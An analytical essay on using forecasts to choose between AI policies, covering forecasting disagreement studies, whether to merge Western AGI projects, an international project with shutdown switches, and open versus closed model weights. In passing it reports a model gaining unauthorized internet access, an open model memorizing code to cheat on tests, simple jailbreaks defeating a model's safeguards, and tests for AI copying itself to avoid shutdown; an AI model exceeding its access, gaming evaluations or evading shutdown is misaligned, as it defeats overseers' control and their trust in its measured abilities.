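Forecasters also use a related measure to find questions that would bring two people closer together. McCaslin and colleagues call it the value of discrimination. It starts with the gain in expected score that each person would get from adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. Taking both directions into account gives their present disagreement, $D_{\text{now}}$. The same calculation on the forecasts they would hold after a yes gives $D_{\text{yes}}$, and after a no, $D_{\text{no}}$. With $\bar p$ as a compromise between their probabilities of a yes, found by taking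 the geometric mean of their odds:

$$\text{value of discrimination} = D_{\text{now}} - \left[\bar p\,D_{\text{yes}} + (1-\bar p)\,D_{\text{no}}\right]$$

The value is positive if the answer should narrow the disagreement and negative if it should widen it, which could happen if two people read the same event as evidence for opposite conclusions.

This measure can also miss a disagreement about what to do. The two legislators who disagree about B, at 30% and 60%, both forecast a 20% risk with several projects. Because they already agree on that forecast, B's value of discrimination is zero, even though B decides how each of them votes. They do disagree about the risk under a centralized project, which one puts at 21.3% and the other at 18.6%, and resolving B would close that gap entirely.

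*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that tried to narrow a wide disagreement between 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued and looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

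Both groups would revise their forecasts after learning whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar organization had found a system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, though often debated, were not strong cruxes. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, which is evidence against their having simply misunderstood each other.

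Most of the gap between the concerned group and the skeptics remained. The institute expected one of the best 2030 questions to close only about 5% of it, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The groups also had mostly different cruxes. The concerned group's top questions were about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, so an answer that changed one group's forecast might not change the other's. Much of the disagreement was about the more distant future. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

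One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. A forecaster can reasonably treat a shift among well-informed colleagues as evidence, but the legislator couldn't learn from it whether inspectors could police a centralized project. Two people with forecasts of 0.12% and 20% could still agree on some precautions, since many of the skeptics regarded their own low forecasts as worryingly high.

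### When the forecast is the right guide

Differences in payoffs are still a good reason to rank questions by how far they move a forecast. B mattered to one legislator's decision and not to the other's because they valued competition differently. Anyone ranking questions for both legislators by their effect on decisions would have to choose whose payoffs to use or calculate the ranking twice. The entropy score needs only probabilities, so people can share it even if they would never agree on how much a competitive market is worth.

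It also lets people compare their reasoning. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes two people who each draw a tree, then look for the branch where their numbers differ or for an event that one of them had never considered. Because the score is simple, people can also use it to test sources of new questions. At a small tournament in 2023, participants judged questions from a modified version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to be more informative on average than those other participants wrote.

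Choosing informative questions is the first step in the forecasting project that McCaslin and colleagues plan. Later, experts and skilled forecasters predict which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would cost, and policymakers then say whether the results are useful. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that questions with higher scores are probably more useful for future decisions, though this depends on the decision.

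The assumption is fair for the weather, because a farmer deciding when to harvest can't change the chance of rain. If rain is the only uncertainty that matters to the farmer, a question whose answer wouldn't change the forecast of rain has no value to the farmer or to anyone else in the same position. Forecasters can discard it without asking about payoffs. The legislator's position is different because each option carries its own risk of disaster.

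A funder deciding how much to spend on a risk is more like the farmer. Suppose the legislator has already voted to keep several projects. The funder can pay for work that would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever its size, or spend the money on another cause that does as much good as removing 2.5 percentage points of risk. At a 20% risk, the work removes 2 points, so the other cause is better. If the funder learns that a developer will gain a large lead, the risk is 30%, the work removes 3 points, and the funder switches to it. Learning the answer to A therefore has a 50% chance of gaining half a point, which makes it worth a quarter of a point. The answer to B is worth nothing to this funder because it leaves the risk at 20%, so both rankings now put A first.

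Most funders can also make small changes to a budget when the forecast changes, so almost any question that moves the forecast has some value. However, the size of the movement matters more than the percentage score. The superforecaster whose answers scored 25% saw a one-in-200 chance that their estimate would rise by about 10 points. Question A scores only 6.5%, but it is certain to move the forecast by 10 points in one direction or the other, which is far more useful for setting a budget.

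Decisions about which problem to work on have the same form. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems despite high uncertainty about its scope, and a much lower probability would weaken the case for sending people to work on it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of the national security professionals surveyed already put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI as high as their own threshold for pursuing US leadership in AI, or higher. For someone with a threshold like that, a question that moves the forecast across it is relevant to the decision as well as to the probability.

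### Published probabilities

The survey of 272 experts behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides the closest thing to a published headline probability. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, the experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if present practices continue, and 11% if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* reports that each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm for 2025 to 2030, and that the researchers averaged the results.

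The 18% can't be used as the chance that a small group gains unchecked power. MIT's fuller definition of catastrophe does include the collapse of democratic norms, but its definition of power centralization covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that distributes benefits unfairly and increases inequality. A few companies could meet that definition while elections and courts still constrained them.

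The drop from 18% to 11% is more useful to a policymaker than either number alone, because it compares two courses of action and suggests that the experts expect precautions to help. It doesn't show which ones, because the experts judged "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" as a single package. To choose among merging AI projects, restricting open weights and increasing oversight, a policymaker would need a separate forecast for each.

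Other recent surveys mostly condition their forecasts on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian today, and that the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then. Authoritarian rule in a few countries could fall well short of extreme power concentration, but this is one of the few published forecasts of AI's effect on who governs.

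The same survey has a real counterpart to question A. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those were the only two scenarios and they were equally likely, learning which one was coming would have an entropy score of 6.8%. But the two forecasts don't compare the safety of one AI project with that of several in either scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030, but that forecast doesn't estimate what effect the restriction would have.

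The Council on Foreign Relations asked about power more directly in the survey reported in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (2026). Almost 70% of respondents expected frontier AI labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities of the outcomes. The questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, had one section on what would shift respondents' estimates and another on policy. Connecting the two would require asking respondents how each possible shift changes the case for each policy.

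For question B, that means asking for five numbers. One is the chance that checks are workable. The other four are the risks under several projects and under a centralized project, each with workable and with unworkable checks. These are enough to calculate what the answer to B is worth. Readers with different payoffs can use the same numbers, so the survey keeps most of the advantage of a shared ranking.

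McCaslin and colleagues let their interviewees use any link between events, causal or not. That is fine for prediction, but it can mislead about the effect of a policy. Suppose governments mostly merge AI projects in wartime, when power grabs are more likely anyway. A good forecaster would report a higher risk after a merger even if merging made the country safer. To learn the policy's effect, researchers should ask forecasters for the risk with and without a merger, assuming a coin toss decided whether to merge.

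## One AI project or several

To estimate the risk with and without a merger, a forecaster needs an account of what the merger would change. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives one, though without numbers. Tom Davidson did the original thinking, and Hadshar helped develop it and write the paper. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people do. Centralizing would mean merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leader. Most of the projects are American, so in practice the US government would have to do it.

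Merging AI projects into one would affect how hard developers race, how easily outsiders could steal their models, and how much power one organization holds. Forethought is very unsure whether the overall result would be good, but its best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power to an extreme degree and probably wouldn't make AI much safer. Forethought also lists the main ways this guess could be wrong, and most of them could change which strategy is best.

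### Whether China would speed up

A developer in a close race has less time for safety work and can't easily pause at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Forethought argues that the further ahead of China the US is, the less it needs to race. Pooling all Western computing power might speed up American development and so reduce racing, since a bigger lead leaves more time to slow down later.

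Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose the lead is nine months and merging the US projects would bring American AGI forward by six months. If China does nothing, the lead grows to 15 months. If China merges its own projects and gains eight months, the lead falls to seven months, so the US merger has made the race closer.

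China could also try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Merging might not even speed up American development, because a merged project might be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead.

This crux favours centralizing if China lacks the chips to keep up or if the US merges its projects unusually efficiently, but not if China responds in kind. Forethought expects a strong response, and much of its verdict depends on that expectation, which is based on reasoning about incentives rather than evidence about Chinese decisions. In 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline might calm a crisis,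 but it is little evidence of how China would react to a merger.

### Whether several companies can keep their models secure

Merging AI projects would leave thieves with fewer security systems to attack. A single project would have more money for defence than any one company, and probably access to the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so states might attack it harder and sooner. If it employed far more people in far more buildings than the separate companies would, it could even be easier to get into.

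If several companies have equally good models, a thief needs to break into only one of them. Suppose there are four such companies, and each has a 90% chance of preventing theft for a year. If their chances are independent, there is about a 66% chance that all four succeed. A single project would be safer as long as its own chance stayed above 66%, so it could attract much more serious attacks and still be the safer option. The case for merging is weaker if the companies share weaknesses and so tend to fail together, or if the only company that thieves can break into has models a year out of date.

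Forethought sees no reason in principle why the US government couldn't protect several projects, either by providing security itself or by requiring it from companies with large profits at stake, but acknowledges that its authors are not security experts. If only a centralized project could resist a capable state, that would be a strong argument for merging. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep model weights away from weaker groups than from China, which has the skill to attack a hard target and would have a stronger motive to attack a merged project.

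Anthropic's recent work shows that a company can tighten its security without a merger. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The number of fixes is hard to interpret because it reflects both Anthropic's effort and how much was wrong. A better test would be whether a team with a state's resources could still steal the model weights.

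### Whether regulation can restrain a race between companies

A merger would end most racing between Western companies, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. How much this helps depends on how bad the racing would otherwise be. Merging gains little if regulation can keep the racing within safe limits, but the case for it is much stronger if regulation is bound to fail.

Competition can also improve safety. Forethought notes that rivals have reasons to scrutinize one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an executive with a stake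 in the theory, and he accepts that commercial pressure also pushes companies away from safety.

Events in 2026 suggest that companies can slow down alone, but only a little. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them gained unauthorized internet access, and said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Meanwhile, Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, so a company that pauses alone loses time without necessarily slowing the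 others.

The companies could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes similar skepticism among other current and former officials, who think existing law already allows companies to cooperate on safety. A 2014 policy statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't clearly cover the agreements that would restrain a race, which concern the pace of development or the timing of releases.

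An agreement between companies on how fast to develop AI would itself be a small step towards centralization, because the companies would be acting partly as one. Outsiders might not be able to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

Legislation would avoid this problem by imposing the same limits on everyone. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and to let the government block training or releases. But by early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its fixed costs and startups couldn't. If he is right, regulation meant to make several projects safe could reduce their number.

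Verification is another weak point. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given less, partly to protect their intellectual property.

So far this evidence leans towards centralizing. It is weaker than it looks, though, because the US government would need more power and political support to merge its leading AI companies than to impose a waiting period on them. In most futures where it could merge them, it could probably have imposed the waiting period instead. The best evidence for merging on these grounds would be a waiting period that became law and failed.

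### Whether a single project would keep to its checks

Forethought expects a merger to concentrate power in several ways. The project would gain its former rivals' resources. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, which would make a secret loyalty easier to hide. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely. It would work more closely with the government than each of several companies could, because the president has limited time.

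A careful design could reduce each of these effects. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could require the project to disclose its capabilities and forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies. In the narrowest version, the project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage of building a model. Several private companies would do the later training and sell the products. This would end the race to train bigger models while keeping competition in everything else.

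However, the government could withdraw all these arrangements by changing its policy. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, but a centralized project would share its technology only as long as the rules required it. Forethought has seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules. This is question B from the legislator's example, in which merging was the better choice only if the chance of workable checks was above 44%.

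Even the narrow version lets one organization decide who gets a licence. A single point of control attracts people who want power, and it insulates whoever holds it from the colleagues, customers and rivals who would normally push back. Good intentions give limited protection, because well-meaning people seldom imagine themselves abusing power. Everyone else would depend on the project's permission even if it behaved well. Several projects would help if they kept one another in check, but not if they colluded, and three dominant projects would still be a heavy concentration of power.

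The number of companies is also a poor measure of their independence from the state. The federal government acquired stakes in 41 companies during the second Trump administration, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump has considered adding Nvidia. Asked whether the US could take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A government that owned large shares of several competing developers could gain much of the influence it would have over a merged project, even if they still competed for customers. Keeping them separate would then offer less protection than Forethought assumes.

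### Whether automated research gives the leader a lasting lead

The lead one company would gain from automating research depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. Suppose each doubling of AI capability doubles the speed of research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, and progress keeps accelerating. If each takes three times as much work, it arrives in 50% more time, and progress slows.

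Accelerating AI progress can turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. When capability doubles once a year, a company three months ahead is a quarter of a doubling ahead. When it doubles every month, the same three months amount to three doublings, so the leader's systems are eight times as capable as its rivals'. If progress then slowed, the gap would shrink, and to keep its advantage the leader would have to use the gap while it lasted, for example by sabotaging other companies' research.

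AI clearly does more AI research than it used to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its next generation. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, though Amodei says today's AI can't yet build its own successor without people, according to Freedom Bunker. Business Standard reports that Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits and used scores from an automated evaluator to improve them, without human input between rounds. Some of the resulting circuits were at least ten times better than published ones.

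None of this measures the strength of the feedback loop. If coding takes up half of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before, so research is less than twice as fast. Quantum circuits are also an unusually favourable case because a program can score each design quickly, whereas testing a new training method may take weeks of expensive computing. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

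Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, even though AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. This is evidence against a lasting lead today, but only weak evidence about the future, because companies would also be close together in the early stages of a strong feedback loop.

In the legislator's original example, a large lead raised the risk equally under both options, so learning whether one would appear (question A) was worth nothing. Forethought gives a reason to doubt that assumption: merging adds less risk if power will concentrate anyway. Suppose merging adds 6 points of risk while rivals are close enough to constrain the leader, but only 1 point once they have fallen far behind. The legislator values the safety and security benefits of merging at 3 points in either case. Merging is then 3 points worse without a large lead and 2 points better with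 one. At a 50% chance of a large lead, merging is half a point worse on average, so the legislator keeps the projects apart. Learning the answer to A is now worth 1 point, because there is a 50% chance that it would lead the legislator to merge the projects and gain 2 points.

Governments can also affect how large the lead becomes. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, which would limit how far behind they could fall. Amodei's waiting period might help too, depending on who has to wait. Anthropic's 14-day version covers only models that advance the frontier. A law limited to those models would hold back the leader while a company two months behind kept using its latest model for research.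 If every company had to wait after training a model, they would all slow down but stay in the same order.

### Whether centralization is inevitable

Some people accept that a single project is dangerous but think one will come anyway, so they would rather design it well now. Forethought considers three reasons to expect one and concludes that none of them proves it will happen.

AI development could end up in a single project for three reasons. The first is the cost of training. As it rises, fewer companies can afford it, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition might also produce enough innovation to make up for the duplicated work, and antitrust law restricts monopolies. The second reason is that automated research might make one company unbeatable, though measures like weight-sharing could prevent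 that. The third is national security, which will probably draw the government in, but it could use defence contracts and partnerships without merging projects.

If centralization were certain, the only choice left would be how to design the single project. But even a moderate chance of centralization can affect whether to merge now. Suppose a carefully planned merger today carries a 21% risk, a hasty merger in a later crisis carries 30%, and several projects that never merge carry 18%. Planning a merger now is the better choice if the chance of a hasty one is above 25%. If the government could prepare a good design in advance without using it, and this cut the risk from a crisis merger to 23%, the threshold would rise to 60%. Anyone who thinks a merger is likely but not certain should therefore find out how much a prepared design would help before pushing to merge now.

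The US moved closer to its AI companies in 2026 without merging them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation and relied on what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in remaining independent. These events are mild evidence that a merger is not inevitable, but a serious attack or a sudden Chinese advance could change the politics quickly.

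| Crux | Answer that favours centralizing | Answer that opposes it | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would China speed up in response? | No, so the US lead grows | Yes, so the race gets closer | Almost none; a new hotline covers incidents |
| Can several projects resist theft? | No, only a single project can | Yes, with government help | Anthropic improved its security, with no public test against a state |
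| Can regulation restrain racing? | No, companies keep racing | Yes, at a tolerable cost | Short voluntary delays and no binding law |
| Would checks on one project hold? | Yes, even when it is very powerful | No, it could discard them | Government stakes weaken independence even without a merger |
| Will one developer gain a lasting lead? | Yes, so merging adds less concentration | No, rivals can still constrain it | AI does more research, but US companies remain months apart |
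| Is centralization inevitable? | Yes, so it is better to plan it | No, several projects can last | Closer ties with government, but no merger |

### Speed, management and the number of attempts

Merging AI projects might slow progress, which someone worried about losing control of AI might welcome but someone worried about China might not. Historical evidence on whether a merger would slow progress is inconclusive. The Manhattan Project sped up work on the atomic bomb, but there was hardly any Western work for it to centralize. Progress in nuclear fusion slowed after funding narrowed to a few large designs. Some people blame the narrowing, while others say the necessary materials didn't exist yet.

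Comparing the two options at the same date can also mislead, because most of the risk depends on how capable the AI is. If a merger brings a given capability forward by a year, society has a year less to prepare for it. It would be fairer to compare the options when their systems are equally capable, and to count any lost preparation time as a disadvantage of merging.

A more direct objection to a single project is that it might be badly run. A president could put someone in charge who neither understands the dangers nor cares about them. If each project independently has a 30% chance of being well run, then having five projects rather than one raises the chance of at least one well-run project from 30% to 83%.

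The same arithmetic can also favour merging. If each project has a 5% chance of building a catastrophically dangerous system, five independent projects have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Unlike the argument about racing, this one would apply even if none of the projects were in a hurry. The projects probably use similar methods and make similar mistakes, which would bring the true figure closer to 5%. The benefit of having five sets of managers may be smaller for the same reason.

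Which calculation matters more depends on whether good AI systems can contain a bad one. If a single dangerous system could do irreversible damage before anyone stopped it, every extra project adds danger. If defenders usually win, a well-run project can protect the world from a badly run one. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is wrong, the case for fewer projects is much stronger. Forethought judges racing and theft less important than power concentration, partly because it puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour merging projects.

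### An international project

An alliance of governments could run a single project, so that no country controlled it alone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a version based on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global communications satellite network. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

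The US would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide ordinary matters alone, and no coalition could outvote it on anything. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions would include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to place on its values, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person. The US would need at least five other founders to agree, so any four of the others could block a major decision.

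The proposal includes safeguards in case members break the rules. The project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders. Half of its computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. This partly answers Forethought's earlier doubt that a powerful project would respect its checks, because other governments could physically stop it. But they would have to notice the abuse and act before the project became strong enough to disable the switches. The proposal also concedes that the US might reject the switches.

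The arguments for such a project are strongest if automated research produces a very large lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which the first developer of AGI quickly builds superintelligence, gains overwhelming power and becomes in effect a world government. A private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its own government could take it over. If one did, its chief executive might become a dictator, since corporate boards and shareholders have no experience of restraining political power. Forethought argues that this possibility strengthens the case for democratic governments running the project together, under temporary rules that they must later renegotiate.

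The 2024 analysis instead favoured keeping the Western projects separate. The two are compatible because Forethought considers only what would be desirable in this scenario and leaves out many other considerations. But the choice depends heavily on how strong the feedback loop is. If rivals can catch up, competition between well-regulated companies limits each company's power. Otherwise, one organization will hold enormous power, and it is better for several democracies to have a say in what it does.

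The Intelsat proposal tentatively favoured an international project, but its author has since become more hesitant. This is partly because he now thinks AI improving its own software is more likely to have only modest effects, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems follow their developers' intentions. Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue this line of research.

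A smaller project might keep most of the benefits. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and leave companies free to build systems for purposes such as forecasting. This would slow the feedback loop without giving the project control over every use of AI. However, the proposal leaves open whether it is technically possible to limit one capability without the others, and a model that writes excellent software is probably also useful for AI research.

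### Whether design matters more than the number of projects

Forethought says the difference between good and bad versions of each option seems much larger than the difference between one project and several. A centralized project could be an accountable institution with open markets and strong checks, or it could give unchecked power to a few people close to the president. Several projects could operate under well-targeted rules, or under rules that waste safety staff's time and prevent nothing. Forethought therefore recommends working to improve both options instead of pushing for or against a merger.

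The claim is plausible, but the recommendation doesn't follow from it directly. The best and worst versions of almost any policy differ more than two policies differ on average. The recommendation depends on how likely each version is and how much anyone can change that likelihood. Forethought also notes that good versions of both options depend on the US government doing its job well, so they are likely to succeed or fail together.

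Suppose the government is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Suppose also that under a competent government, the risk is 10% with a centralized project and 12% with several, while under an incompetent one, the risks are 35% and 28%. The quality of government then changes the risk by 25 points for one project and 16 for several, while the number of projects changes it by at most 7. These figures fit Forethought's claim, but the number of projects still matters, because choosing several lowers the average risk from 22.5% to 20%.

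Someone who couldn't influence that choice could try to make competent regulation of several projects more likely. They would have to raise its chance from 50% to about 66% to save the same 2.5 points. Whether design is the better thing to work on therefore depends on whether an improvement that large is achievable. Design may also be the only part of the problem that a researcher with no say over a merger can affect.

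Design also affects the choice between the options. Learning that the government will be competent would make merging 2 points safer than keeping several projects, so the answer is worth 1 point to a legislator who hasn't yet voted. Part of this uncertainty is about checks on a centralized project, which people can study before any merger. They could write the rules in detail, then ask experienced officials and security specialists to find ways for a determined project head to evade them. If the specialists kept succeeding after the rules had been revised several times, the legislator would have a strong reason to vote against merging, even if every other crux favoured it.

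## Open or closed model weights

Someone has to decide who else may hold finished frontier AI models, however many projects build them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut anyone off from the model. Supporters of open weights value this because it limits what leading developers can do to everyone else. The developer also can't take the weights back, and opponents fear this because it puts dangerous capabilities permanently within reach of criminals and hostile states.

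*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from Microsoft and its co-signatories dated July 24, 2026, argues that open weights let companies, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. The signatories say that customers can run these models wherever they like, so no single supplier can lock them in, and that competition keeps the gains from AI out of "a few hands". They also argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure whose flaws outsiders couldn't detect. They concede that modified versions of published weights are hard to trace, but respond that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

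The letter began with 25 signatories and now has more than 250. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at first, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. OpenAI and Google have since signed, but Anthropic has not. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the large technology companies behind the letter have a business interest in open models. Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and many signatories want to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI signed. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. But the letter is mostly about competition between businesses, and having a competitive market for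 AI products is not the same as being able to resist a group seizing power.

Much of the case against openness now rests on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build a cyber exploit from start to finish without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House select committee on China, also reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

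Open weights could help or hinder a power grab, depending on who attempts it. A developer that keeps its weights closed can refuse to serve outsiders who are planning a coup, but no one can cut off their access to an open model they have already downloaded. If the plotters run the developer, or the government that gives it orders, closed weights leave them with a capability that their opponents lack. Someone who mainly fears insiders therefore has a stronger reason to favour open weights.

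### Whether power comes from weights or computing capacity

Suppose a company has a million AI chips, a university has a thousand, and both have the same weights. The company can run a thousand times as many copies of the model. If power comes from the size of an AI workforce, as it does in the economic route to concentration, publishing the weights leaves the company almost as dominant as before.

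Other uses need far fewer copies. A newspaper checking a government's claims, or an opposition party looking for traps in a bill, might need only a few copies of a good model that nobody can take away. Open weights therefore do more to counter epistemic interference than economic concentration. The case for releasing them is strongest if a modest amount of computing power is enough to resist a powerful group.

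The computer scientist Andy Konwinski supports openness but doubts that weights alone are enough. He writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars and that universities can barely get access to the systems built on their own research. The browser maker Mozilla is more optimistic. Its report on open AI, summarized in Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), finds that capable open models increasingly run on fairly modest hardware. But only 51% of developers who use open models get them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla, which signed the July letter, mostly blames poor tools and a lack of trust rather than the models.

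The US and Chinese governments are trying to control different resources. A US rule announced on November 16 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that would give a Chinese-owned company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). China's draft export rules focus on the weights. Foreigners could use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but running it on infrastructure abroad would fall under the controls, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

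If computing capacity matters most, chip controls can limit what people do with a model even after its developer has published the weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at that stage, but only at the right chokepoints. A chip shortage would also limit the people whom openness is supposed to empower. The choice between open and closed weights therefore depends on whether keeping a powerful group in check takes more computing than doing serious harm. If a few hundred chips are enough for a damaging cyberattack but far too few to compete with a leading developer, openness adds more danger than protection.

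### How far open models trail the frontier

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were generally about four months behind closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the open model GLM-5.3 has since scored, on Epoch's index of cyber tests, where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Mozilla, which gives scores rather than a time lag, put the best closed model at 60 and the best open models at 54 in spring 2026, when the leading open model of a year earlier had scored 22.

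Tests can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, the best result it had recorded for an open model. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had memorized some of the relevant code, which makes its ability harder to measure.

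The published figures also compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. If a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model six months behind the public frontier is nine months behind that developer. The longer figure is the relevant one for judging whether open models can keep the leading developer in check.

The lag also depends partly on what the leaders choose to sell. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of the apparent progress of Chinese models to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company preparing to use its AI against everyone else could stop selling access to its best model. Its imitators would then fall further behind just when others most needed them to keep up. The gap would grow even faster if automated research were speeding up the leader's progress.

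Even an accurate lag figure wouldn't settle whether to publish weights. A shorter lag gives outsiders a model closer to the leader's, so they can check the leader's claims and compete with it. It also gives attackers a more capable model and everyone else less time to prepare. The next table uses invented numbers to show two legislators who agree that both effects shrink as the lag grows, but disagree about how quickly.

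| | Lag | Concentration risk removed by open weights | Misuse risk added | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First legislator | 4 months | 5 points | 3 points | Open |
| First legislator | 12 months | 1 point | 2 points | Closed |
| Second legislator | 4 months | 3 points | 5 points | Closed |
| Second legislator | 12 months | 2 points | 1 point | Open |

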